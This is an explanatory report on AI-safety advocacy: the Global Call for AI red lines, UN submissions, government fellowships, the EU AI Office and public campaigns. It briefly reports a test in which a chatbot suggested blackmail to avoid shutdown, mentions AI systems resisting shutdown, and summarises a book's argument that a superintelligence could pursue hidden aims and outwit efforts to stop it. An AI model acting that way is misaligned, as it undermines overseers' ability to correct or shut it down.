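Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that turning the call into action would be difficult. The organisers had suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states could then open negotiations on a treaty by the end of the year.

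In their own account of the follow-up, the organisers describe contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries, six workshops in five countries and a UNESCO subgroup on red lines. Participants in every workshop raised the same six dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The organisers mention a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by the governments that met there. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the call asked for.

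Segerie (2026) reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the G7's latest ministerial declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, after an earlier one had named no such risks. However, the latest declaration gave priority to child safety and left out loss of control. The organisers count the US vice president, JD Vance, among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. This is hard to reconcile with Segerie's description of the Trump administration as actively hostile to AI governance at the UN. If the United States refuses to take part through the end of 2028, Segerie expects to have to defer much of CeSIA's strategy.

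### The submissions to the UN

The Geneva meeting was part of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had invited written submissions. CeSIA collected all 1,534 and searched them for exact words. Segerie published the results in July 2026 as evidence that even organisations interested in AI governance seldom mention the worst risks. A reader then had an AI model, Claude, check every submission for concern about losing control of AI, and Segerie used another version of Claude to examine some of them more closely.

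| What the submission contained | Number | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% | CeSIA |
| A call for "red lines" | Over 200 | 13% | CeSIA |
| Concern about loss of control or similar | 108 | 7% | The reader |
| Risks from biology | 32 | 2% | CeSIA |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% | CeSIA |
| Explicit concern about existential risk | About 9 | 0.6% | Segerie |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% | CeSIA |

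The figures of 7 percent and under 1 percent differ for two reasons. First, an exact search misses anyone who describes a danger in other words, and the reader rightly objected that many submissions discussed takeover without using the term. Second, the two figures measure different things. By existential risk, Segerie means humanity dying out or permanently losing its power to decide its own future, and developers can lose control of an AI system without either happening. In the sentence Claude picked out from MIRI's submission, for example, MIRI warns of systems whose developers can't reliably "predict, audit, or correct" them. That sentence is about control and doesn't mention extinction, though MIRI has warned of extinction for years.

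Segerie's figure is probably a little low. He looked only at the 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had labelled as being about AI pursuing its own goals, while the reader's check had flagged 108. Seven more explicit warnings among the rest would raise the share above 1 percent. Both counts depend on an AI model's judgement. Even if all 108 submissions had been about existential risk, 93 percent of submissions would not have mentioned it.

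Segerie attributes some of this silence to self-censorship. The counts can't confirm that, because they don't distinguish organisations that hid a fear of extinction from those that had no such fear or that wrote about their own field, such as schools or privacy. He also calls the requests for red lines spontaneous, but some may have come from the 90 or so organisations that had signed the Global Call. A red line can also be about anything from surveillance to child safety. At least 20 times as many submissions asked for red lines as warned explicitly of existential risk, the fear that led CeSIA to promote red lines.

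### How far policymakers have come

Segerie divides policymakers' understanding into four levels. At level 0, policymakers know that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1, they are convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and at level 2, they actively work to prevent one. At level 3, they keep doing so even if they are alone or it harms them somewhat politically. Segerie puts roughly three members of the US Congress at level 3. About 40 others had discussed human-level AI or loss of control in public by mid-2026, which he counts as level 0 or 1.

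One reader proposed eight levels instead, and Segerie accepted the change. The longer scale starts with people who have never heard of the risk and separates those who agree in private from those who say so publicly. This distinction matters when comparing ControlAI with CeSIA, because ControlAI's signatures record public agreement, while much of CeSIA's work aims at private agreement.

Segerie estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He includes the advisers, officials and leading journalists around the people at the top. His estimate is an impression from his own meetings, mostly in continental Europe and international bodies, rather than the result of a survey. He thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met there were below level 0, and he says he knows less about the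 United States. He runs an organisation that exists to hold such conversations, so he has more experience of them than most people but also a reason to think they are needed.

If he is right, the number of people to reach is small. Samuel Buteau briefed about 135 Canadian lawmakers in under a year and a half, and at that pace ten people could brief 1,000 policymakers in roughly a year. In practice the briefings would take longer, because a president's adviser is harder to meet than a backbencher. Segerie also expects a single half-hour meeting to change almost nothing, and thinks policymakers need to hear the same message several times from independent sources.

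### Whether to name extinction

The organisers of the Global Call hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction". Segerie said at the launch that centring the message on it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. Advisers and early signatories had told the team that policymakers found "losing meaningful human control" more concrete. The phrase also covers what would happen before most of the worst outcomes. One reader agreed, adding that talk of extinction makes it easy to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

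Another reader worried that leaving superintelligence out of the examples would make it seem less serious. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" and still got its signatures, and Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the people who advised it to talk about current issues were wrong. But ControlAI was asking lawmakers, who can speak for themselves more freely than the head of an international organisation. Nobody has tried both wordings on the same group, so Segerie's prediction about the heads of state remains untested.

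Segerie's view of candour has shifted since the launch. Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed the Global Call, later prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They hoped it would gain them access to senior officials, and feared that those officials would stop reading if it named a risk they didn't believe in. The final text refers to "unacceptable risks" but doesn't name one, not even cyberattacks. Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign and pushed for more specific wording. CeSIA declined and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

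He calls the other groups' choice defensible, and he still thinks a first meeting needn't begin with human extinction. His main argument against hiding the risk is that a recommendation is easily dropped when officials don't know the reason for it. Suppose a ministry requires companies to report any AI system that resists being shut down, because a trusted adviser suggested the rule. When companies complain about the cost, an official who has never heard of loss of control will have no good reason to keep it.

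An organisation that speaks candidly can still lose its access to officials. Segerie says that officials invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious institution, and that groups known only for advocacy can advance only so far in international bodies. He suggests dividing the work between insiders and outsiders, or inviting officials to hear someone who has less to lose. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, has arranged for policymakers to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe almost certain. Segerie says some of them left shaken.

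Cautious groups may also overestimate the penalty for speaking plainly. The article on the OECD's website mentions "a substantial risk of extinction", with a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own.

Segerie now says CeSIA made a mistake in removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the Global Call's questions and answers, and another in taking the page about risks off its website to look more institutional. One reader warned that an official who had just heard about extinction from another group might check CeSIA's website, find nothing and conclude that the danger wasn't real. The reader also noticed that CeSIA's online summary of its own UN submission listed biological risks, cyberattacks and child safety but not loss of control, which even Anthropic mentions among its policy priorities. Segerie replied that nearly all of CeSIA's influence comes from other work, and that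 restoring the explanation of AI risks was on its to-do list.

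## Placing technical specialists in government: Horizon fellows and the EU AI Office

CeSIA can brief a minister's adviser, but the adviser may not use the briefing. Some people who worry about AI have concluded that they would achieve more as advisers themselves, so they take jobs in legislatures and government agencies instead of lobbying the people who work there.

### The case for working inside government

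Staff write much of what politicians say and sign. Before a hearing, an aide might draft the questions a senator will ask the head of an AI company. It is harder to answer with a speech when the question is who can halt a training run, and whether anyone ever has, than when it is whether the company takes safety seriously. The same aide may later draft a bill, or a memo on how to vote on someone else's. Because politicians rely on staff they trust, even fairly junior aides can make a big difference, as 80,000 Hours argues in *AI policy in the US government*.

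Staff are also in place when a decision comes suddenly. In the three crises that gabsherm describes, the prepared text came from people inside government. A more recent example is the US Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. By June an executive order had put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and given it a leading part in designing the test that decides which models count as most capable. Some agencies with important tasks had at most a handful of people working on AI, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. One more expert could let such an office do noticeably more.

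But few people would have guessed that the Treasury was the department to join. The Commerce Department already had a centre that tested advanced models, but the order gave Commerce's standards agency only a consulting role. Someone who had joined that centre to be near the big decisions would have seen those decisions move to another department, although Commerce regained some influence within weeks.

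The third argument is that laws fail without people to carry them out. 80,000 Hours thinks implementation is often a bigger obstacle than a lack of good ideas. Its example is the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. Deaths kept rising through 2022.

Many AI rules also assume technical methods that don't exist. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the methods then available. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date protocols, but for many risks nobody had yet devised an evaluation. Both the EU and the United States expected companies to report when they were training a large model,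 but there was no way to verify whether a company was doing so. Officials enforcing such rules have to judge whether a company's own tests are good enough, and those who can't follow the tests have to rely on the company's judgment.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies and pays them to work in Washington. According to *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026), Binghamton University's reprint of Horizon's announcement, applicants for the 2027 group answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience, and past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors.

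Successful applicants train part-time online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. They then meet policy specialists over a weekend in Washington. In April and May they apply to the offices that interest them, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Nearly all find a host, and most get several offers. Horizon pays their salaries, but the host directs and supervises their work. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment.

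Applications for 2027 closed in August 2026, and most fellows will start the following summer. Because that is slow for anyone hoping to use a policy window, Horizon started a second programme in mid-2026, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who could be useful from their first day. Ogar (2026) lists its terms in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

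| Level | Typical experience | Where fellows work | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | Federal agencies, Congress or think tanks | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | As above, in more senior roles | $190,000 or more |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | Executive branch only | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
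| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | Executive branch only | $250,000 or more |

Horizon reported having more than 85 fellows and alumni in its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* advertisement, and more than 100 a year later. It says that over 90 percent of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, a category that can include think tanks. TechCongress, which runs a similar fellowship placing technologists in Congress, uses a stricter measure. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows, or 27 percent, had become full-time congressional staff. The two figures don't show that Horizon does better, because a TechCongress fellow who moved to a federal agency would count under Horizon's measure but not under TechCongress's.

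### What the fellows have changed

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether Horizon's fellows improved a law, a regulation or an official decision. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge based its assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, on placements and interviews. Every fellow it spoke to said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, let alone the effect on policy.

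Career figures can't fill this gap. The 90 percent includes biotechnology fellows and fellows who are sceptical about AI risk. Horizon also selects capable people who already want to work in policy, and some of them would have found government jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would give a better estimate of the fellowship's effect. Researchers would still have to establish what a fellow did that another employee in the same job would not have done, and whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

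The most specific claims about influence come from a critical Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in autumn 2025. Horizon itself says that one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls", which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Another fellow studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who later sponsored the antitrust bill for AI companies, had a Horizon fellow in his office while it was drafting letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

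Banks's office didn't answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Many national security conservatives supported export controls for their own reasons, so Banks may have wanted the bill anyway. A fellow's presence in the office doesn't by itself prove influence, whether Horizon's critics or its supporters cite it.

### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, described the funder as an organisation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, that was covertly wielding influence across Washington. Critics objected that a donor with views on AI policy and connections to affected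 companies was paying people who help write that policy.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, also ran its own Technology Policy Fellowship, which offered much the same training and placements and has since closed.

Horizon depended on a few donors for much of its funding. Public filings record $30.1 million in grants to it between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. About two-fifths came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who were also Open Philanthropy's main backers. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy people in technology, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

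Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". The conflict-of-interest charge is easier to support than the claim that the industry is placing its own staff. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, and its largest recorded donor is a foundation. But Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in AI policy as well as a philanthropic one.

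Horizon told the Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", that it doesn't select fellows for their beliefs, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. Some evidence supports this account. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic claims about AI or arguing against heavy regulation.

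This answers the charge that donors give fellows instructions, but donors can still affect policy by choosing which kinds of expertise Congress gets for free. If a foundation pays for AI specialists and nobody pays for specialists in rural hospitals, committees will tend to give AI more attention, even if no fellow speaks to a donor. Some people would call that a public service, since the alternative source of free expertise is often a company's lobbyist, but this influence is still a reason to tell the public who is paying.

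Nonprofits can legally pay the salaries of fellows working in Congress or the administration under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, the Washington Examiner reported. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, defended the law in a later Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He said that Congress had passed it to bring technical academics into government and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

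In 2025, after Politico's report, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally from the shares, but as long as the charity keeps them, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### The EU AI Office

Europe has few people to enforce its AI Act. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to carry out the law. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, obtain access to them, order companies to fix problems and impose fines. Its case teams combine technologists, lawyers and administrators. For example, when a company submits its safety tests, a technologist might rerun them, a lawyer might decide whether the results show a breach, and an administrator might request the documents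 the company left out.

The office started hiring well before it had these powers. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had recruited some well-regarded specialists, including the Oxford researcher Jan Brauner, but it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024.

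The office seems to have missed its target. In 2026, shortly before the new powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds.

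That July the Commission invited applications for about 40 more enforcement jobs. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission says it will fill them during 2027 if the budget allows, so the first of these recruits will arrive at least five months after the powers took effect. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the office will have about 180 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. The European Commission (2026) also advertised for an assistant whose main tasks might include helping to recruit the enforcement staff.

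Pay is one reason the EU AI Office has difficulty hiring technical specialists. In autumn 2025 it was offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. That is a good salary in most of Europe, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over a million dollars a year. The new contracts initially last only one year, though they can be extended up to six. Recruitment takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited.

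The office can hire only EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI specialists is very small and that many of them move to the United States or to cities other than Brussels.

Britain's AI Security Institute grew much faster, even though it started only a year earlier.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
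|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit, plus others | About 90 |
| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Legal powers over AI companies | Information, access to models, corrective orders, fines | No equivalent law |

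Money explains only part of the difference. The British government let the institute pay more than normal civil service rates and freed it from many of the usual procedures. Ian Hogarth, its chair, likened it to a start-up within government. The institute's jobs are also easier to advertise, because its staff study advanced models and don't have to run a regulatory system. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Unlike the AI Office, the institute has no legal powers, but Britain has built up more expertise there than the EU has in its office.

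### What these jobs demand and how they can do harm

Some of these jobs don't require a technical background. The AI Office is looking for paralegals, people who can track a dozen investigations at once, and lawyers with at least two years' experience in fields such as competition or product safety law. Candidates must speak two EU languages and pass a standard test.

Most US federal jobs require American citizenship, though some congressional offices can hire permanent residents and many think tanks will hire foreigners. Nearly all of Horizon's Rapid Response posts are in Washington. The most sensitive agencies require a security clearance, which can take a year or more, and current drug use generally rules a candidate out, even where state law permits it. 80,000 Hours warns of long hours, poor job security and high turnover, which can lead to burnout. It advises most people against starting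 in a junior civil service post, because promotion to a position of influence usually takes too long.

American government jobs can also tie a person to one party. Almost every post in Congress is partisan, and White House appointments usually go to supporters of the president. Republican offices may not hire someone who has donated to Alex Bores's congressional campaign, for example. An election can therefore end a person's government career or interrupt it for four years, and the movement has reason to have people in both parties.

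These jobs are attractive because they carry power, but that power also makes mistakes more harmful. Few people read a misguided think tank report, and its author can correct it, but a bad regulation may last for decades. 80,000 Hours lists three ways well-meaning officials could do harm: tying AI safety to one political camp, holding back technology that would have done great good, and giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. The AI Office could give that false impression even if nobody there made a mistake, because a minister elsewhere in Europe might reasonably assume that an agency with the power to fine the world's largest AI companies also has enough people to examine their models.

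## Warning the public: expert statements, a book, a film and online video

A specialist in the AI Office or an aide in the Senate can do only what elected politicians allow, and politicians pay attention to voters. Some advocates have therefore warned the public about AI. Between 2023 and 2026 their best-known efforts were two short statements with famous signatories, a bestselling book, a documentary film and a growing number of online videos.

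### Why a public warning might change policy

A senator who supports a bill on outside safety audits makes enemies in the AI industry, and gains something in return only if some constituents say their vote depends on it. Voters who tell a pollster they agree with the bill may not care enough to reward a politician who supports it.

Visible agreement among experts can work faster and with fewer people. A minister risks ridicule by warning that AI could kill everyone, but can more safely report that several Nobel laureates have said so. Segerie's memos similarly give French officials a source to cite. MIRI expects policymakers to respond much more when they hear serious concern from both specialists and the general public.

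People dispute how much the experts agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A minister preparing for a press conference may miss that an expert can deny the danger is imminent and still think extinction is a risk worth preventing.

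### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm later sponsored SB 1047, published the 22-word extinction statement in May 2023. Signatories had to agree only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a scientist who wanted a moratorium and a chief executive who was building the technology could both sign.

The Statement on AI Risk has most clearly influenced later documents, including ControlAI's British statement, which repeats its claim about extinction. Its effect on AI companies is harder to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept building more powerful models after their heads signed it.

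The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. They include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a papal adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders and Prince Harry (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). None of the signatories Hardin names runs a leading AI company.

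The signatories don't all interpret the statement the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support would count as strong. This vagueness probably helped attract such a mixed group, as it did for the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

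More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the end of the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number at over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. That is fewer than the roughly 200,000 people who wrote to British MPs during the Big Ask, and signing a web page takes less effort than writing a letter. The British bill of September 2026 would impose a similar prohibition, but ControlAI drafted it after two years of its own briefings, so it is hard to say what the statement contributed.

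### The book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers train a very large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and can't read most of what goes on inside it. The system may therefore acquire aims that look harmless in training but turn out quite different once it is far more capable. A superintelligence with such aims, they argue, would have no use for people and could outwit any attempt to stop it. They conclude that nobody should build one with anything like present methods, and they want an international agreement to halt the work and monitor the chips it requires.

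The book became a New York Times bestseller and gave interviewers a reason to discuss the subject, including some who doubt its thesis. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, interviewed one of the authors on his personal channel. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the argument seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Opponents have tried to link the book to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reporters found that a Substack account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about the book. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A post about a book is weak evidence that the book caused a crime, and its authors were asking for a treaty. But readers who take the title literally may feel that ordinary politics is too slow, so advocates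 have a reason to condemn violence whenever they describe the danger.

### The film

The Canadian director Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, started work on *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* when he was about to become a father. He and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, asked AI executives, researchers and critics about the future. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Roher said he was "really scared" and was struggling to separate what he had learned from the rest of his life.

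Focus Features released *The AI Doc* in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The box-office site The Numbers lists takings of $1,271,825 over two weeks but no production budget. At $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw the film. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend. By April the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

The film reached Netflix by mid-September, and the Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now easily watch it. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) lists the ten most-watched English-language films for 14 to 20 September. *The AI Doc* is not among them, so it had fewer views that week than the tenth film's 2.2 million. It may have joined the service partway through the week, and Netflix doesn't offer it in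 every country. Even 220,000 views would be twice the cinema audience, so most of the film's viewers may still come from streaming.

The Center for Humane Technology's co-founders appear in the film, and the center has tried to turn viewers into campaigners by asking them to share it with five people and host a screening. The center also offers a discussion guide, a report on the laws and design standards it wants, and membership of a group called the Human Movement. Ticket sales don't measure how many viewers did any of this or later wrote to a politician.

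### Video makers, paid and independent

ControlAI struggled to build an audience from nothing. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established channel drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. Other groups also worked with people who already had viewers. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley spent eight weeks teaching about a dozen experienced creators to cover AI, and required that 60 percent of what they posted in that time be about its effects on society.

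These creators can reach people who would never look up an AI safety organisation. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, makes TikTok videos about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70 percent women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora. However, sponsors get less of their own message across, because some of the videos they pay for never mention extinction and several of the creators post mostly about other things.

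Platforms also reward whatever makes people click. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it. He then found a more extreme detail in the company's paper and replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. The detail was real, but viewers who later learn that it came from an artificial test may be slower to believe the next warning.

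### What an hour of attention costs

The best public data on cost come from 80,000 Hours, which started a YouTube channel called AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The second was about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that had called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours published the results in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the others.

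| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Minutes watched per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The *AI 2027* video cost $160,000 and was watched for 1.4 million hours, or 525 minutes per dollar. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared such figures with the price of advertising. An advertiser on YouTube pays about three cents for a 15-second view, which buys roughly eight minutes per dollar, so the video got more than 60 times as much viewing per dollar as an advertisement would. It also drew more than seven times as many hours of viewing as the film did in American cinemas.

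The cost depends partly on how staff time is valued. 80,000 Hours spent about $50,000 directly and valued 450 hours of work at $110,000, or about $240 an hour. Abramovitch and Chen used a lower value and arrived at a total of $126,000. A much larger problem is that the calculation is based on a video that turned out to be a hit. 80,000 Hours had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. If 50,000 people had each watched for about nine minutes, an hour of attention would have cost about $20, and a dollar would have bought three minutes, less than it buys in advertising. A funder choosing among unmade videos can't know which will succeed. The MechaHitler video also did well, which suggests skill as well as luck, but 80,000 Hours could also promote its work in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people.

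Minutes watched also don't show who was watching. Abramovitch and Chen tried to correct for this by multiplying each channel's minutes by three scores, for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the rater agrees with that message. The agreement score can be as low as minus one, so a popular video that the rater thinks harmful counts against its maker. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Mox, a San Francisco venue recruiting 20 video makers for a paid fellowship, advertised its own estimate of about 120 minutes per dollar.

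Such scores are easy to dispute. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interviews and short clips about AI, replied that the figures for his short videos understated his watch time tenfold and overstated his costs threefold. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch refused to change the costs because he had deliberately counted the weeks Trazzi worked without pay. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, is an example of why the adjustment matters. Before any adjustment, his channel delivered roughly 32 minutes per dollar, a small fraction of the *AI 2027* video's total. Yet everyone Abramovitch asked about AI safety video makers named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him.

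Viewing time also doesn't measure what viewers did afterwards. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get people to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and a larger channel got 1.4 million views but far fewer emails. If British lawmakers had received all 2,000 emails, the evaluators' estimate of one new supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails implies that the video gained one or two supporters, a modest but measurable result.

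80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It wants viewers to act but hasn't settled on what they should do. It guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. By that estimate, the *AI 2027* video cost between 34 cents and $34 for each benefit equal to an hour of reading. A reader who works on animal welfare pointed out that her movement had made documentaries for years without clear evidence that they were a cost-effective way to help animals.

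Another reader objected that the *AI 2027* video did not make clear how much the scenario relies on its authors' judgement. An engaging half-hour video can leave viewers more confident in a forecast than the forecasters are.

### Why widespread concern moves few votes

Polls show that the public is uneasy about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 percent more excited than concerned, and 38 percent felt both equally. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that 72 percent of people surveyed in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2025 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023.

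The Future of Life Institute released its own poll of Americans with the superintelligence statement. According to Hardin's summary, 73 percent supported robust regulation, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because the 95 percent would include people who want light regulation and a fast American programme, as well as people with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is closer to supporting it, but the poll comes from a group campaigning for a ban, and Hardin's summary omits the wording of the questions.

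All these figures measure agreement with something the pollster has brought up. They do not measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people name unprompted as important. Gallup has long measured salience in the United States with the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

A person's honest answers to the two kinds of question can seem to conflict. A nurse facing a large rent increase says yes when asked whether companies should wait before building superintelligence, because caution sounds sensible and she gives up nothing by agreeing. When asked for the country's most important problem, she says housing, because she has been worrying about it all week. If 640 people in a thousand also say companies should wait, but only ten of those 640 name AI as the most important problem, a politician who supports waiting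 is taking a popular position but can gain very few votes from it.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction lowest among possible harms from AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The ranking doesn't compare AI with issues such as housing or health care, but it suggests that if AI does become a leading issue, politicians will satisfy most worried voters with rules on jobs or chatbots for children and never mention loss of control. The G7 ministers who gave priority to child safety did much the same.

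A few thousand people who will change their vote over AI could decide a close primary, which a large majority with only a mild preference could not do. In elections, the people who sent emails after the Siliconversations video therefore matter more than the same number who watched a longer video and did nothing. Randomised tests can show which messages change opinions, but people also weigh concerns such as rent when they decide how to vote.

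### Whether raising the alarm speeds up the race

Richard Ngo objects that alarm without concrete proposals tends to start a race. People who are warned about a very powerful technology, but hear of nothing specific to do about it, may decide that the safest course is to build it before somebody less responsible does.

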